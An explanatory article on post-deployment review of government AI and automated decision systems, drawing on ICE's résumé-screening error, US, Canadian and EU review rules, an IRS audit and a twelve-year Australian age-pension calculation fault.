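# How Government Agencies Review an AI System's Decisions After Launch

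## What is reviewed, and how decisions depart from purpose

Public agencies use software to grant benefits, choose cases for investigation, score risk and sort documents. Post-deployment review is any check of the decisions such a system makes once it is in use. The reviewer compares those decisions with the system's intended function, meaning what the agency approved it to decide, for whom, on what grounds and for what purpose. Agencies do some reviews themselves, and outside auditors, courts and journalists do others.

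In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had a mandate to hire 10,000 new officers by the end of the year. Recruits with police experience took a four-week online course, while everyone else had to spend eight weeks at a federal academy in Georgia, training in immigration law, firearms and physical fitness. ICE used an AI tool to identify the experienced recruits from their résumés. According to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), the tool selected anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

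ICE identified the mistake in mid-fall, more than a month into the hiring drive. Staff then reviewed the new hires' résumés by hand, and the misplaced recruits had to go back to the academy. NBC News attributed this account to two unnamed officials and did not report how ICE found the mistake or what kind of software the tool was. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, confirmed the error, describing a "technological snag" that affected about 200 hires. The detail about the word "officer" comes only from the two officials.

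### The five steps of a decision

An agency's decision about a person runs through five steps, and the recruit case has something at each of them.

1. Input data: the résumé, in the applicant's own words.
2. System output: a label that marks the applicant as an experienced officer or not.
3. Staff action: ICE puts the recruit on the online course or sends them to Georgia. NBC News did not report whether anyone read the résumé before acting on the label.
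4. Notice to the person: the recruit learns which course to take. In a benefits case this would be the letter that grants or refuses the money and explains how to object.
5. Later effect: the recruit turns up at a field office, with or without the academy's classes in law and firearms, and in time goes out to arrest people.

A review has to say which of these it counts as "the decision", because the findings depend on that choice. The officials told NBC News that the tool had marked the majority of new applicants as experienced, and that many of those had never worked in a police force. In a fuller reply that appears in The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*, DHS said the error affected 200 of 12,000 hires, or less than 2%. Both statements can be true, because the officials were counting labels and the department was counting people it had hired.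 The spokesperson added that ICE had not hired two-thirds of "the applicants", which may mean the mislabelled applicants. If so, the tool mislabelled roughly 600 people and ICE hired 200 of them. The officials could not say how many recruits had gone out on arrests before ICE caught the error. DHS maintains that none did so without "appropriate training and credentials".

The department's figure of "less than 2%" uses all 12,000 hires as its denominator, although only recruits without police experience could be put on the short course by mistake. DHS expected experienced recruits to make up more than 85% of new hires, which leaves at most 1,800 without experience. The 200 misplaced recruits are about 11% of that group, or roughly one in nine. This estimate is rough because the 85% was a forecast and the tool seems to have sorted résumés for only part of the hiring drive.

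Checking only the labels would also have missed the training that recruits received as a result. Later in 2026 the DHS inspector general, an independent auditor inside the department who reports to its head and to Congress, examined the two courses. CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring* reports that recruits took the online course at their own pace and could retake its exams without limit. Some finished in under two hours, and one passed an exam on the 32nd attempt. More than half needed less than a week, according to Mother Jones' *ICE deployed recruits after a few hours of online training* (2026). Neither article mentions the résumé tool, and the inspector general left the vetting of recruits to a future report, so the audit does not tie any mislabelled recruit to a particular harm. But a wrong label probably deprived a recruit of more training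 than the nominal gap between four weeks and eight suggests. Even a perfectly accurate tool would still have sent real police officers to a course that some of them completed in a few hours.

Official classifications also depend on which step is considered. US federal guidance treats AI as high-impact, and attaches extra duties to it, when the output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that DHS put 35 of its law enforcement uses for 2025 in that class. An agency can argue that a tool falls outside such a class because a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised DHS for making this argument about ICE tools that translate and extract information from email and mobile phones, which the department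 had classed as not affecting rights. The information may still be used in an investigation or a prosecution, and people tend to defer to a machine's output. The objection seems right, at least for the purposes of review. An agency can establish from its procedures that a person reviewed the output before anyone acted on it, but it needs evidence from real cases to know whether that person ever changed anything.

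### Four kinds of departure

Decisions can part from the intended function in four ways, and each calls for a different comparison. (The examples that follow are invented.)

The software may apply its rules incorrectly. For example, a housing grant may be open to anyone who earns under 20,000 a year, but the system refuses a man who earns 19,000 because it reads his monthly payslip as a weekly one. A reviewer finds this kind of error by comparing outputs with the written specification, and programmers can usually fix it without anyone rethinking the policy.

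Software can also do exactly what its specification requires and still produce an unlawful or unwanted result. For example, a sickness-benefit system might close every claim that still lacks a doctor's letter after 14 days, when the statute allows 28. Technical tests will always pass, so the reviewer has to compare the specification with the law and with the purpose of the benefit. That work suits a lawyer or an experienced caseworker more than an engineer.

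Sometimes the cases or the law change while the software stays the same. Suppose a fraud model was trained on claims from shop workers, and then delivery riders begin to apply. The model may give them high scores because their pay is irregular, even though irregular pay isn't evidence of fraud. Drift is a change in the cases a system receives or in how the inputs relate to the right answer. A parliament may also raise an age limit while the software keeps applying the old one. It is useful to compare this year's cases with those the agency had in mind when it approved the system.

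Finally, people may start using the system for a new purpose. A council might build a score to decide which families to offer help, and its fraud team might then use the score to choose whom to investigate. A reviewer who looks only at the families service can miss this gradual spread, known as function creep, because the score may be working as planned there.

The recruit tool shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a faulty tool from a faulty request. The tool failed if ICE asked for one that finds people with police experience, but if somebody specified a search for the word "officer", it did as specified and the specification was bad. NBC News did not report what ICE had asked for, so an outsider cannot say which happened. The training requirements also changed in June 2026, when, CBS News reported, DHS announced a return from the 42-day academy course to the earlier 72-day one.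 Had the tool still been running, a wrongly labeled recruit would from then on have missed another 30 days of instruction.

### Three kinds of system

Agencies and reporters use "AI" loosely, and what a reviewer should look for depends on the underlying technology. Suppose a résumé-sorting tool receives two résumés that are identical except that one says "compliance officer" and the other "compliance manager".

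In a rule-based system, which applies rules written by people, a faulty rule about the word "officer" will flip the label for every applicant who meets its condition. This can do a great deal of damage quickly, but the damage is easier to trace. Once someone finds the rule, they can search past cases for everyone it affected, provided the agency kept the records.

A learned model's rules come from past examples, such as the résumés of earlier recruits whom staff had already sorted. In such a model, the word "officer" would typically raise an applicant's score, but it would change the label only for people already near the cut-off. A model that is right 95% of the time gives about 2,000 wrong answers in 40,000 cases, and nothing in an individual case shows that its answer is wrong. To estimate the error rate, the reviewer needs a sample of cases and an independent view of the right answer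 in each. The reviewer should also check whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups.

Language models, the learned models behind chatbots, take in text and produce text. Their answers can vary with the wording of the instruction, irrelevant phrasing in the résumé, and the version the supplier is running. The same résumé, submitted twice, may get two different labels. The decision record (the stored inputs, system version, output, staff action and notice for one case) therefore has to include the exact instruction, or nobody can try to reproduce the result. ICE uses a language model on tips from the public. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's inventory of AI uses, describes a model that writes a summary for the analyst to read before the tip itself, in a process that helps staff more quickly reach tips recommended as urgent. DHS lists it as not high-impact. If a summary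 left out the important sentence, the error would be hard to spot, because the analyst might just get to that tip later or read it with the wrong idea in mind.

Officials who saw only the recruit tool's results might not be able to tell whether it was a fixed rule that flagged anyone with a certain word, or a learned model or language model that had come to rely heavily on that word. Running the two-résumé test a few hundred times on different applicants would probably show which it was. Many real systems combine a learned score, a fixed cut-off that somebody chose, and perhaps a language model that drafts the letter, so a reviewer has to find out which part produced the mistake.

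### Tests, monitoring, re-evaluation and appeals

A test before launch would probably have caught the recruit tool's mistake if the test cases had included a compliance officer. The tool would have scored perfectly on a test set of only police officers, teachers and accountants. Testers find the errors they think to look for, but they find others only by chance, which is unlikely when a defect is rare. Suppose a faulty rule affects one case in 1,000. A random test of 300 cases has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing it. In a system that handles 200,000 cases a year, the same rule will affect about 200 people. Even if all 300 test cases are decided correctly, the true error rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence.

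That arithmetic holds only if the test cases resemble the live ones, and they may not. ICE was offering signing bonuses of $50,000, which may well attract résumés unlike those already in the files. A test also cannot cover things that do not exist yet, such as next year's law or the second use that another department will find for the output. Staff behaviour is hard to test in advance too. Mother Jones reported that the Trump adviser Stephen Miller demanded daily updates on the pace of hiring, and a trial on a developer's machine cannot reproduce how that sort of pressure affects how carefully people check a label.

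After launch, monitoring means measuring the system continuously or frequently, often automatically. It tracks how many cases come in, what share get each output, and how often staff depart from that output. Monitoring is cheap and quick, but it misses errors that leave the totals looking normal. DHS expected most of its recruits to have police experience, so a dashboard showing that the tool had labelled most of them as experienced might not have worried anyone. Finding the labelling errors required someone to read the résumés.

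Re-evaluation is a full review, on a schedule or after a trigger, of whether the agency should keep using the system as it is. It reconsiders the system's purpose and legality as well as its error rate, and the agency may switch the system off as a result. ICE's manual check of résumés dealt with the people already misplaced. NBC News did not report whether the agency also reviewed whether to keep using the system as it was.

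In an appeal, which is much narrower, one person contests one decision and an official or a tribunal decides whether it was right. Even if the person wins, the rule behind the mistake can stay in place for everyone else. Appeals are also a skewed sample of cases, since they come from people who received a notice, understood it, were worse off because of the decision and had the energy to object. Several successful appeals on the same point are a good reason to start a re-evaluation, but a lack of appeals is weak evidence that the system is working well. A recruit whom the tool wrongly marked as experienced got a shorter course and had little reason to complain. The people the recruit might later arrest did have a reason, but nobody had sent them a notice they could appeal.

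## What the rules require after launch

Whether an agency must review an AI system again after launch depends on the country and, in the United States, on how the agency has classified the system. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current US federal rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued this memorandum as M-25-21. M-25-21 replaced a stricter memorandum from a year earlier, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024).

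Both memoranda bind agencies but give the public no new rights. Someone harmed by a system would have to rely on another law to sue the agency over a missed review, so OMB, inspectors general and the agencies themselves are mostly responsible for enforcement.

### Which US systems the duties cover

The review duties in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI. M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding whether someone keeps a benefit, detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An agency can treat a listed use as not high-impact if an official documents why it doesn't meet the definition and notifies the chief AI officer, a senior post that every agency must fill. The agency must then publish a summary of its reasons. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could make that decision, based on a documented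 risk assessment, and it had to be reported to OMB within 30 days.

M-25-21 also bears on the dispute over DHS's phone and email tools, which the department had treated as lower-risk partly because a person reviews their output. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so human review alone does not keep a tool out of that category. Under a footnote, however, a tool can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, provided its output isn't a principal basis for the decision.

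Hiring shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate applicants likely falls outside the high-impact class. Pre-employment screening is on Vought's list, so the advice holds only if the AI's output is a minor factor in who gets hired. If a tool ranks 2,000 applicants and staff interview only the top 50, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 1,950, however carefully staff choose among the 50.

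Some systems are entirely exempt from these duties. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices for high-impact AI. Small, short pilot programmes are also exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them.

### What an agency must do while the system runs

Agencies must carry out "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible", looking for harm to the system's performance or security, including anything that may break privacy or civil rights law. They must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the context of use or the data. Vought gives no interval for any of this, and "where feasible" may qualify the testing as well as the human review.

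That wording suits drift better than it suits a fault present from the start. If a benefits model has used the wrong income threshold since its first day, there is no change for the monitoring to detect. The agency would have to find the fault through its general duty to look for adverse impacts, and would do so only if somebody thought to compare the decisions with the statute.

Before launching a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment, a written account of the system's purpose, data, benefits and risks, and must update it "periodically". The assessment must include a schedule for reassessing the system and procedures for reassessing it after a significant modification, which includes a major change of purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment and record any gaps. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's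 comments and sign.

An agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use doesn't comply with these practices or if the agency cannot properly reduce the system's risks. If a system performs below an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan for taking it out of use until it is fixed.

A chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and government-wide policy allow. Agencies can set stricter rules. The National Law Review reported that the National Archives permits waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

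FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* describes a DHS directive, in effect since September 2026, that allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses such as improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a waiver must still be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so a waiver of the practices it requires should still have to be recertified yearly and reported to OMB. Bowman's objection therefore applies most strongly to limits found only in DHS's directive, such as its rule against making arrests or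 denying benefits based solely on AI output.

### What M-25-21 changed

The clauses on post-deployment review in the two memoranda compare as follows.

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detect degradation and changes in the effect on rights and safety | Detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its context or its data |
| Human review | At least once a year, and after significant modifications | Periodic, "where feasible" |
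| Testing during use | New real-world testing in every review | Testing "where feasible", with no interval |
| Independent reviewer | For every review, an internal authority with no direct role in developing or operating the system | For the impact assessment, a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Unequal outcomes | Monitor specifically for discrimination against protected groups | Look for adverse impacts, including possible breaches of civil rights law |
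| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them | No separate duty to tell them |
| Appeal | Human consideration and possible remedy, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Failure to comply | Stop from December 1, 2024, unless OMB grants an extension of up to a year | Stop; agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document compliance |

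The change to the independent reviewer requirement may matter as much as the loss of the yearly interval. Young required each review to include someone who was not involved in developing or operating the system. Under M-25-21, the team that runs the system can do the entire periodic review, even though its members chose the system's settings and may have vouched for it to their managers. The loss of the duty to notify people also makes appeals less useful as evidence, because people who don't know that software was involved in a decision are less likely to question the software.

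The government dropped the yearly review before it had been proven in practice. Agencies had to start following M-24-10's practices by December 1, 2024, so the first annual reviews would have been due around December 2025. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 eight months before that. Nobody knows how many agencies would have done the reviews on time or what they would have found.

### Systems that run on fixed rules

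M-25-21's definition of AI, like M-24-10's, excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Simplicity doesn't exempt a system, so a learned model with three inputs is covered if it helps decide who gets a benefit. The definition doesn't cover a program that uses 4,000 hand-written rules to refuse the same benefit on its own.

Whether M-25-21 covered the résumé tool that ICE used on its recruits depends on how the tool worked. The memorandum applied if the tool was a learned model but not if it was a hand-written keyword search, even though each recruit would have ended up on the same wrong course either way. ICE called the tool AI, but that does not settle whether it met the memorandum's definition. If it did, the duties for high-impact AI would have applied only if the tool's label was a principal basis for a significant decision about the recruit.

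Many systems combine a learned model with fixed rules. The model may produce a fraud score, and a rule may then suspend every payment that scores above 80. M-25-21 applies to functions that implement or rely on AI, which on a natural reading includes a rule that acts on the score. It would not include an unrelated rule in the same program, such as one that miscalculates the claimant's income before the model scores the case.

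The definition excludes systems that follow human-written rules because it would otherwise cover almost all office software, including payroll and spreadsheets. Faults in written rules are also easier to trace, but that helps only if somebody reads the rules and compares them with the law, which M-25-21 doesn't require. Privacy law and the ordinary law on administrative decisions still apply to rule-based systems.

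### Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. Its definition includes "rules-based systems" as well as machine learning. A spreadsheet falls outside the directive unless officials use it to decide somebody's case, so the directive can include simple software without covering all office software.

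Under clause 6.3.2, a named senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, must develop processes to monitor the system's outcomes "on a scheduled basis". The monitoring is meant to guard against unintentional results and verify that the system complies with the legislation behind the programme. Checking against the legislation can catch a specification that is itself unlawful, which technical tests miss.

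Clause 6.1.3 requires the official to review and update Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The department must publish the results. If it bought the software, it must keep every released version and secure the government's right to test those versions, or authorise outsiders to test them, in an audit, an investigation or a court case. By contrast, an American agency without access to a supplier's code can meet M-25-21's pre-launch testing requirement by querying the system and examining its answers.

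The Canadian directive requires "scheduled" monitoring but sets no interval, so a department could monitor a system only once every three years. Unlike M-25-21, the directive doesn't order agencies to discontinue non-compliant uses, and relies instead on the general penalties for breaking Treasury Board policy. Outside experts must review the riskier systems, but they do so before launch. These provisions come from the April 2023 revision. The Treasury Board must reconsider the directive every two years, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check for a later version.

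### The European Union

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system. Public agencies are usually deployers, but an agency that builds a system for itself can be both.

Article 72 makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it after it goes on the market. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from deployers, and check that the system still meets the act's requirements. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation using the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national regulator and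 suspend use. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them, and to update the assessment when they find it is out of date.

Dividing the duties between supplier and agency makes sense for faults that only one of them can see. A supplier with 40 customers may notice an error too rare to stand out in any one agency's cases, while the agency knows which refusals a tribunal overturned. But the division depends on the two sharing information, and police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data. An agency that checks only what the instructions mention may also miss the effects of its own procedures. The act again mostly leaves out rule-based software, since its preamble excludes systems that run solely on rules written by people.

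None of these duties yet binds an agency that uses AI to decide benefits. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date applies to uses the act lists by purpose, including public benefits, policing and migration, and the second to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

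| Regime | Who reviews | What they review | How often | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, M-25-21 | The agency; an uninvolved colleague reviews the impact assessment | Performance, security and adverse impacts of high-impact AI | Periodically, on the schedule in the agency's own assessment | Reduce the risk, or stop using the system |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The senior official in charge of the programme | Outcomes and compliance with legislation, including in rule-based systems | On a schedule, and when function or scope changes | No specific duty to stop; general penalties for breaking policy |
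| EU, provider (from December 2027 for listed uses) | The supplier | Performance and continued compliance with the act | Throughout the system's lifetime, with no fixed interval | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system |
| EU, deployer (from December 2027 for listed uses) | The agency | Operation against the instructions; effects on fundamental rights | Continuing, with updates when the rights assessment goes out of date | Suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator |

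### What agencies have done since April 2026

Only the American deadline has produced much evidence on compliance. After it passed on April 3, 2026, FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their uses, others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the date entirely. FedScoop's examples of agencies that had complied included the Labor, State and Veterans Affairs departments, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency.

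These agency-level results don't give a government-wide count of compliant uses or waivers. An agency with 40 compliant high-impact uses and an agency that had reclassified all of its high-impact uses could both report that they had met the deadline. Reclassifying a use may be proper, because the definition depends on what the output is used for, but it is also the easiest way to comply. Practice had varied from the start. FedScoop reported in 2025 that agencies differed in how they decided what was high-impact and in how far they followed the required practices.

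In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published a report on five high-impact AI uses already in operation at the tax agency. All five help the IRS select its workload, which includes choosing tax returns to examine. Two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21, so none of the five had a documented assessment under the current rules.

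Records of data testing were worse. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that only one of the five uses had documents describing the tests. Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have done so, but without records nobody else can tell what they checked or repeat the checks later. The records also matter because all five systems draw on an internal data warehouse whose own web page, ExecutiveGov reported, advises users not to rely on it in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

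The IRS agreed to complete assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline. This agreement shouldn't count as compliance until the assessments exist. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether they do, because M-25-21 requires agencies to publish waivers and reclassifications but not impact assessments. Unless a waiver applied, the two uses without an assessment should have stopped in April, but neither ExecutiveGov nor FedScoop reported that the IRS had switched off any of the five systems.

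Some of the delay began at the Treasury Department. IRS managers said that as of July 2026 it had given them no guidance on carrying out the memorandum, although the IRS had adopted its own policy in February. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, also found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop AI tools.

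GAO also found that the agency's inventory of AI uses was incomplete. The number of high-impact uses is unclear. The IRS listed 225 uses in December 2025. FedScoop described 16 IRS uses in the Treasury inventory, of which only one was labeled high-impact, and that tool was not yet in operation. The inspector general's five uses were all in operation, so either they were not among those 16 or the Treasury had given them a different label.

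Five systems are too few to estimate a failure rate for the IRS, let alone for the government. The findings also concern paperwork and data checks, so they don't show whether the five systems pick the right tax returns. An agency could put every document in order without anyone learning whether its system makes the right choices.

### Flexible duties or fixed intervals

The first argument for letting agencies decide when to review their AI systems is limited staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an Agriculture Department technology official's view that the department no longer has the staff to keep a person involved in its AI's work. Periodic review is a different task, but the same shortage would affect it. If a full review takes one person three weeks, reviewing all 225 IRS uses every year would occupy about 15 people full time, and much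 of their effort would go to tools that do little harm when they fail. Vought asks for effort in proportion to the risk, which seems a better use of their time.

A yearly review is too slow for a tool whose supplier changes the underlying model every few months. It also would not have helped with the ICE recruits, because the agency misplaced them and discovered the mistake within a single hiring drive. For a stable system with good monitoring, a review every two years might be enough.

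The main argument for a fixed interval is that other people can check whether the agency has kept to it. If the rule requires a review once a year, an inspector general can tell from two dates that a review is late. If the rule says "periodic" and "where feasible", the agency can reply that the review is coming or that it wasn't feasible, and the auditor has little basis for disputing either claim. Reviews that wait for a trigger also depend on somebody noticing it, and because drift is often gradual, the team that runs a system may be the last to notice.

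Young's yearly reviews would take less staff time than they first appear to, because they were required only for uses that affected rights or safety. At the same assumed three weeks per review, the five tax systems would take one person 15 weeks a year. That seems a modest amount of time for systems that help decide whose tax return the government examines, and an agency could still review a fast-changing tool more than once a year.

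Under M-25-21, an agency can require a review at least once a year by writing it into the reassessment schedule that every impact assessment must contain. An auditor can then hold the agency to that schedule. The two tax systems with no documented assessment had no such schedule for an auditor to enforce.

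## The stated purpose and the record of decisions

Besides a schedule, a reviewer needs a statement of the system's intended function to compare with a record of what the agency decided in each case. The statement must be precise enough for the reviewer to tell when the system has failed to meet it. A reviewer who has only the record can describe the decisions but has no basis for calling any of them wrong. If there is no record, the reviewer can check only the system's design.

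### A purpose that a system can fail

Agencies often give efficiency as an AI system's purpose. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry in Canada's first federal register of AI systems and found that many listed goals such as "reducing workload" and "improving efficiency". A system that wrongly refuses half of all claims could meet both goals, because a refusal is quick and leaves no payments to manage.

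Adding a number does not necessarily help. Australia's age pension is a means-tested payment to 2.67 million older people. The Department of Social Services judges it partly by whether 75% or fewer of those over pension age receive it or other income support. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (2026) notes that this measure doesn't show whether the money went to the right people. If the government mistakenly stopped paying 10,000 poor pensioners and paid 10,000 rich ones instead, the figure would not change.

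Services Australia, the agency that pays the pension, also has a target of paying 97% of the money correctly. It narrowly missed that target in 2022–23 and 2023–24, but the target is too broad to expose a small, persistent fault. Pension spending was A$51.1 billion in 2021–22, so the target allowed about A$1.5 billion of wrong payments that year. One fault in the pension software led to A$19.8 million of overpayments over about 12 years, an average of roughly a thousandth of that amount each year.

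Suppose the stated purpose of a pension calculator is to "improve the efficiency of pension claims". A testable replacement might look like this. (The wording and limits are invented.)

| Element | Testable wording | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People who move to the age pension from another social security payment | Staff also use the system for first-time applicants |
| Decision | Whether the person passes the means test, and the fortnightly rate | The system also sets the debts of people it overpaid |
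| Legal ground | The income and assets tests in the Social Security Act 1991, applied to everything on file, including retirement savings | The calculation leaves out savings that the law counts |
| Error limit | When an officer recalculates a random sample without seeing the system's result, at most 1% of rates differ by over A$5 a fortnight. The agency corrects any known fault within 60 days | Staff report a fault in May and it is still there in August |
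| Excluded uses | Choosing people for fraud investigation | The fraud team ranks its cases by the system's output |

The 60-day clause exists because a fault that affects few people can stay within the 1% limit indefinitely. The official in charge of the benefit should set the limits before launch and write down the reasons, since a project team is likely to choose limits it expects to meet. It helps to know how well the old process worked, because if staff used to get 4% of rates wrong, a limit of 5% would allow more errors than before.

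### Twelve years of a wrong calculation

Services Australia calculates the age pension with the Income Security Integrated System (ISIS), a rule-based system more than 40 years old. In June 2010 the agency released an update that automatically transferred some people to the age pension from other payments. For some of them, ISIS left their superannuation (retirement savings) out of the means test, although the agency already held the details. This understated their means, and some received too much. An internal review later concluded that the fault probably began with the June 2010 update.

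According to the Australian National Audit Office, a case came to light in May 2019. Services Australia released a fix that December and considered the matter closed. Similar cases appeared in 2021 and 2022, until a further fix in December 2022 ended them. In January 2023, the agency identified 175,032 recipients affected since 2010 and estimated the potential overpayment at A$37 million. It later waived 26,409 overpayments worth A$19.8 million, an average of about A$750 each.

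Services Australia told the auditors that no available document lists the age pension rules in ISIS. The rules exist only in the source code, so a lawyer or caseworker who wanted to compare them with the law would have needed a programmer to extract them first. The agency also trained its staff to trust the system's calculations and taught them little about doing them by hand, so staff were badly placed to notice errors.

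Each year Services Australia reassesses the payments of a few thousand recipients (3,311 in 2023–24), but its samples from 2010 to 2022 also did not identify these overpayments. Their rarity may not fully explain this. If the agency sampled about 3,500 people a year throughout, and each overpayment lasted only three fortnights, the samples should have included about four of them. Reviewers may have seen such cases without recognising them, because the agency had no process for calculating payments independently of ISIS.

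In its assurance statement for 2023–24, Services Australia told the Department of Social Services that its controls were "in place and operating effectively". Auditors found that the agency had not tested any age pension transactions after payment that year. Its risk plan for wrong payments caused by software listed staff training, customer education and fraud detection, but no regular testing of the software.

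A written list of rules would not have prevented the fault by itself. The agency had a specification for the 2010 release that called for rigorous testing and close monitoring in the first few weeks. According to the internal review, it was plausible that the testing had been deficient. But a specification for one release covers only what the programmers meant to change. With a current list of all the rules, a reviewer could have compared the means test in ISIS with the one in the law in any of the following 12 years.

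Undocumented rules also make a system harder to replace, because anyone who rebuilds the calculation has to work out whether each oddity is required by law or is a mistake. In 2022, Services Australia piloted a new calculation engine, but it could not accurately assess age pension payments, and the agency kept ISIS. The auditors do not attribute this failure to the missing list of rules.

Services Australia has agreed to write the rules down, as iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules* reported, and to check and report on the accuracy of automated payment rates. It had made a similar promise to finish assessing the risks of its automated processes by the end of 2024, but told the auditors in May 2025 that it had not done so. Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit is following up through its *Inquiry into the administration of the Age Pension*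 (2026), which began in April and covers any matter arising from the audit.

### What to record for each case

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that agencies and companies should design automated decisions so that others can review them afterwards. The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision mostly asks how the official reached it, for instance whether they considered all the relevant factors and no irrelevant ones. A reviewer can ask the same about software by examining which inputs its designers chose, what data it received and what it produced, often without understanding how the model works internally.

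The three Cambridge researchers want agencies to keep records from the first decision to buy or build a system through to any later investigation. They insist that agencies record "what actually occurs" while the system is in use, because daily practice tends to differ from the manual. Their paper proposes a framework without testing it, so it offers no evidence on how many errors such records would expose. An agency also needs more information than a court usually asks for, because a sound process can still produce the wrong pension decision. The record has to contain enough for someone to decide the case again.

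A usable decision record would have roughly these fields.

| Field | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Case number and the time of each step | Which law, rules and deadlines applied |
| Inputs exactly as the system received them, and their source | Whether the system had the right facts |
| Version of the rules or model, with settings and cut-offs | Which other cases the same fault may have affected |
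| Output, including any score | What the system produced before anyone acted |
| What staff saw on the screen | Whether they had enough information to disagree |
| Staff action, who took it and why | Whether a person changed anything |
| Final decision and legal ground | Whether the law allowed it |
| Notice to the person | Whether the person could understand and challenge it |
| Payments, debts, appeals and corrections | What the decision led to |
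| Other teams that received the output | Whether use has spread beyond the approved purpose |

Agencies can easily lose the inputs. Staff update a case file whenever someone moves house or changes jobs, so a reviewer who opens it a year later sees the updated facts instead of the ones the system used. In the Australian case, the savings were on file, and a reviewer reading only the file might have assumed that ISIS had counted them. If the agency had also stored the inputs to each calculation, it could have searched for every transfer in which the file showed superannuation and the calculation used none.

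The Australian National Audit Office found that Services Australia's debt letters do not always explain why the person owes money. Someone who gets such a letter cannot easily tell whether the software made a mistake. This matters for the agency's own reviews because complaints were one of the main ways it learned of software faults.

An agency that buys its software shouldn't expect the supplier's paperwork to fill gaps in its records. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed copies of a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI suppliers to complete. They also interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies. Suppliers often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and their answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that an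 agency needs. The forms are voluntary and many are public, which gives suppliers legal and commercial reasons to withhold detail. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation. An agency would do better to write a right of access to version histories and logs into the contract.

### What a public register adds

A public register lists an agency's systems, not its individual decisions. Canada's register, published in November 2025, covers 409 systems in 42 federal bodies. Das and colleagues counted its entries by user, developer, status and type of data. They then coded by hand what departments had written about the technology, the office procedures around it and the judgement left to staff.

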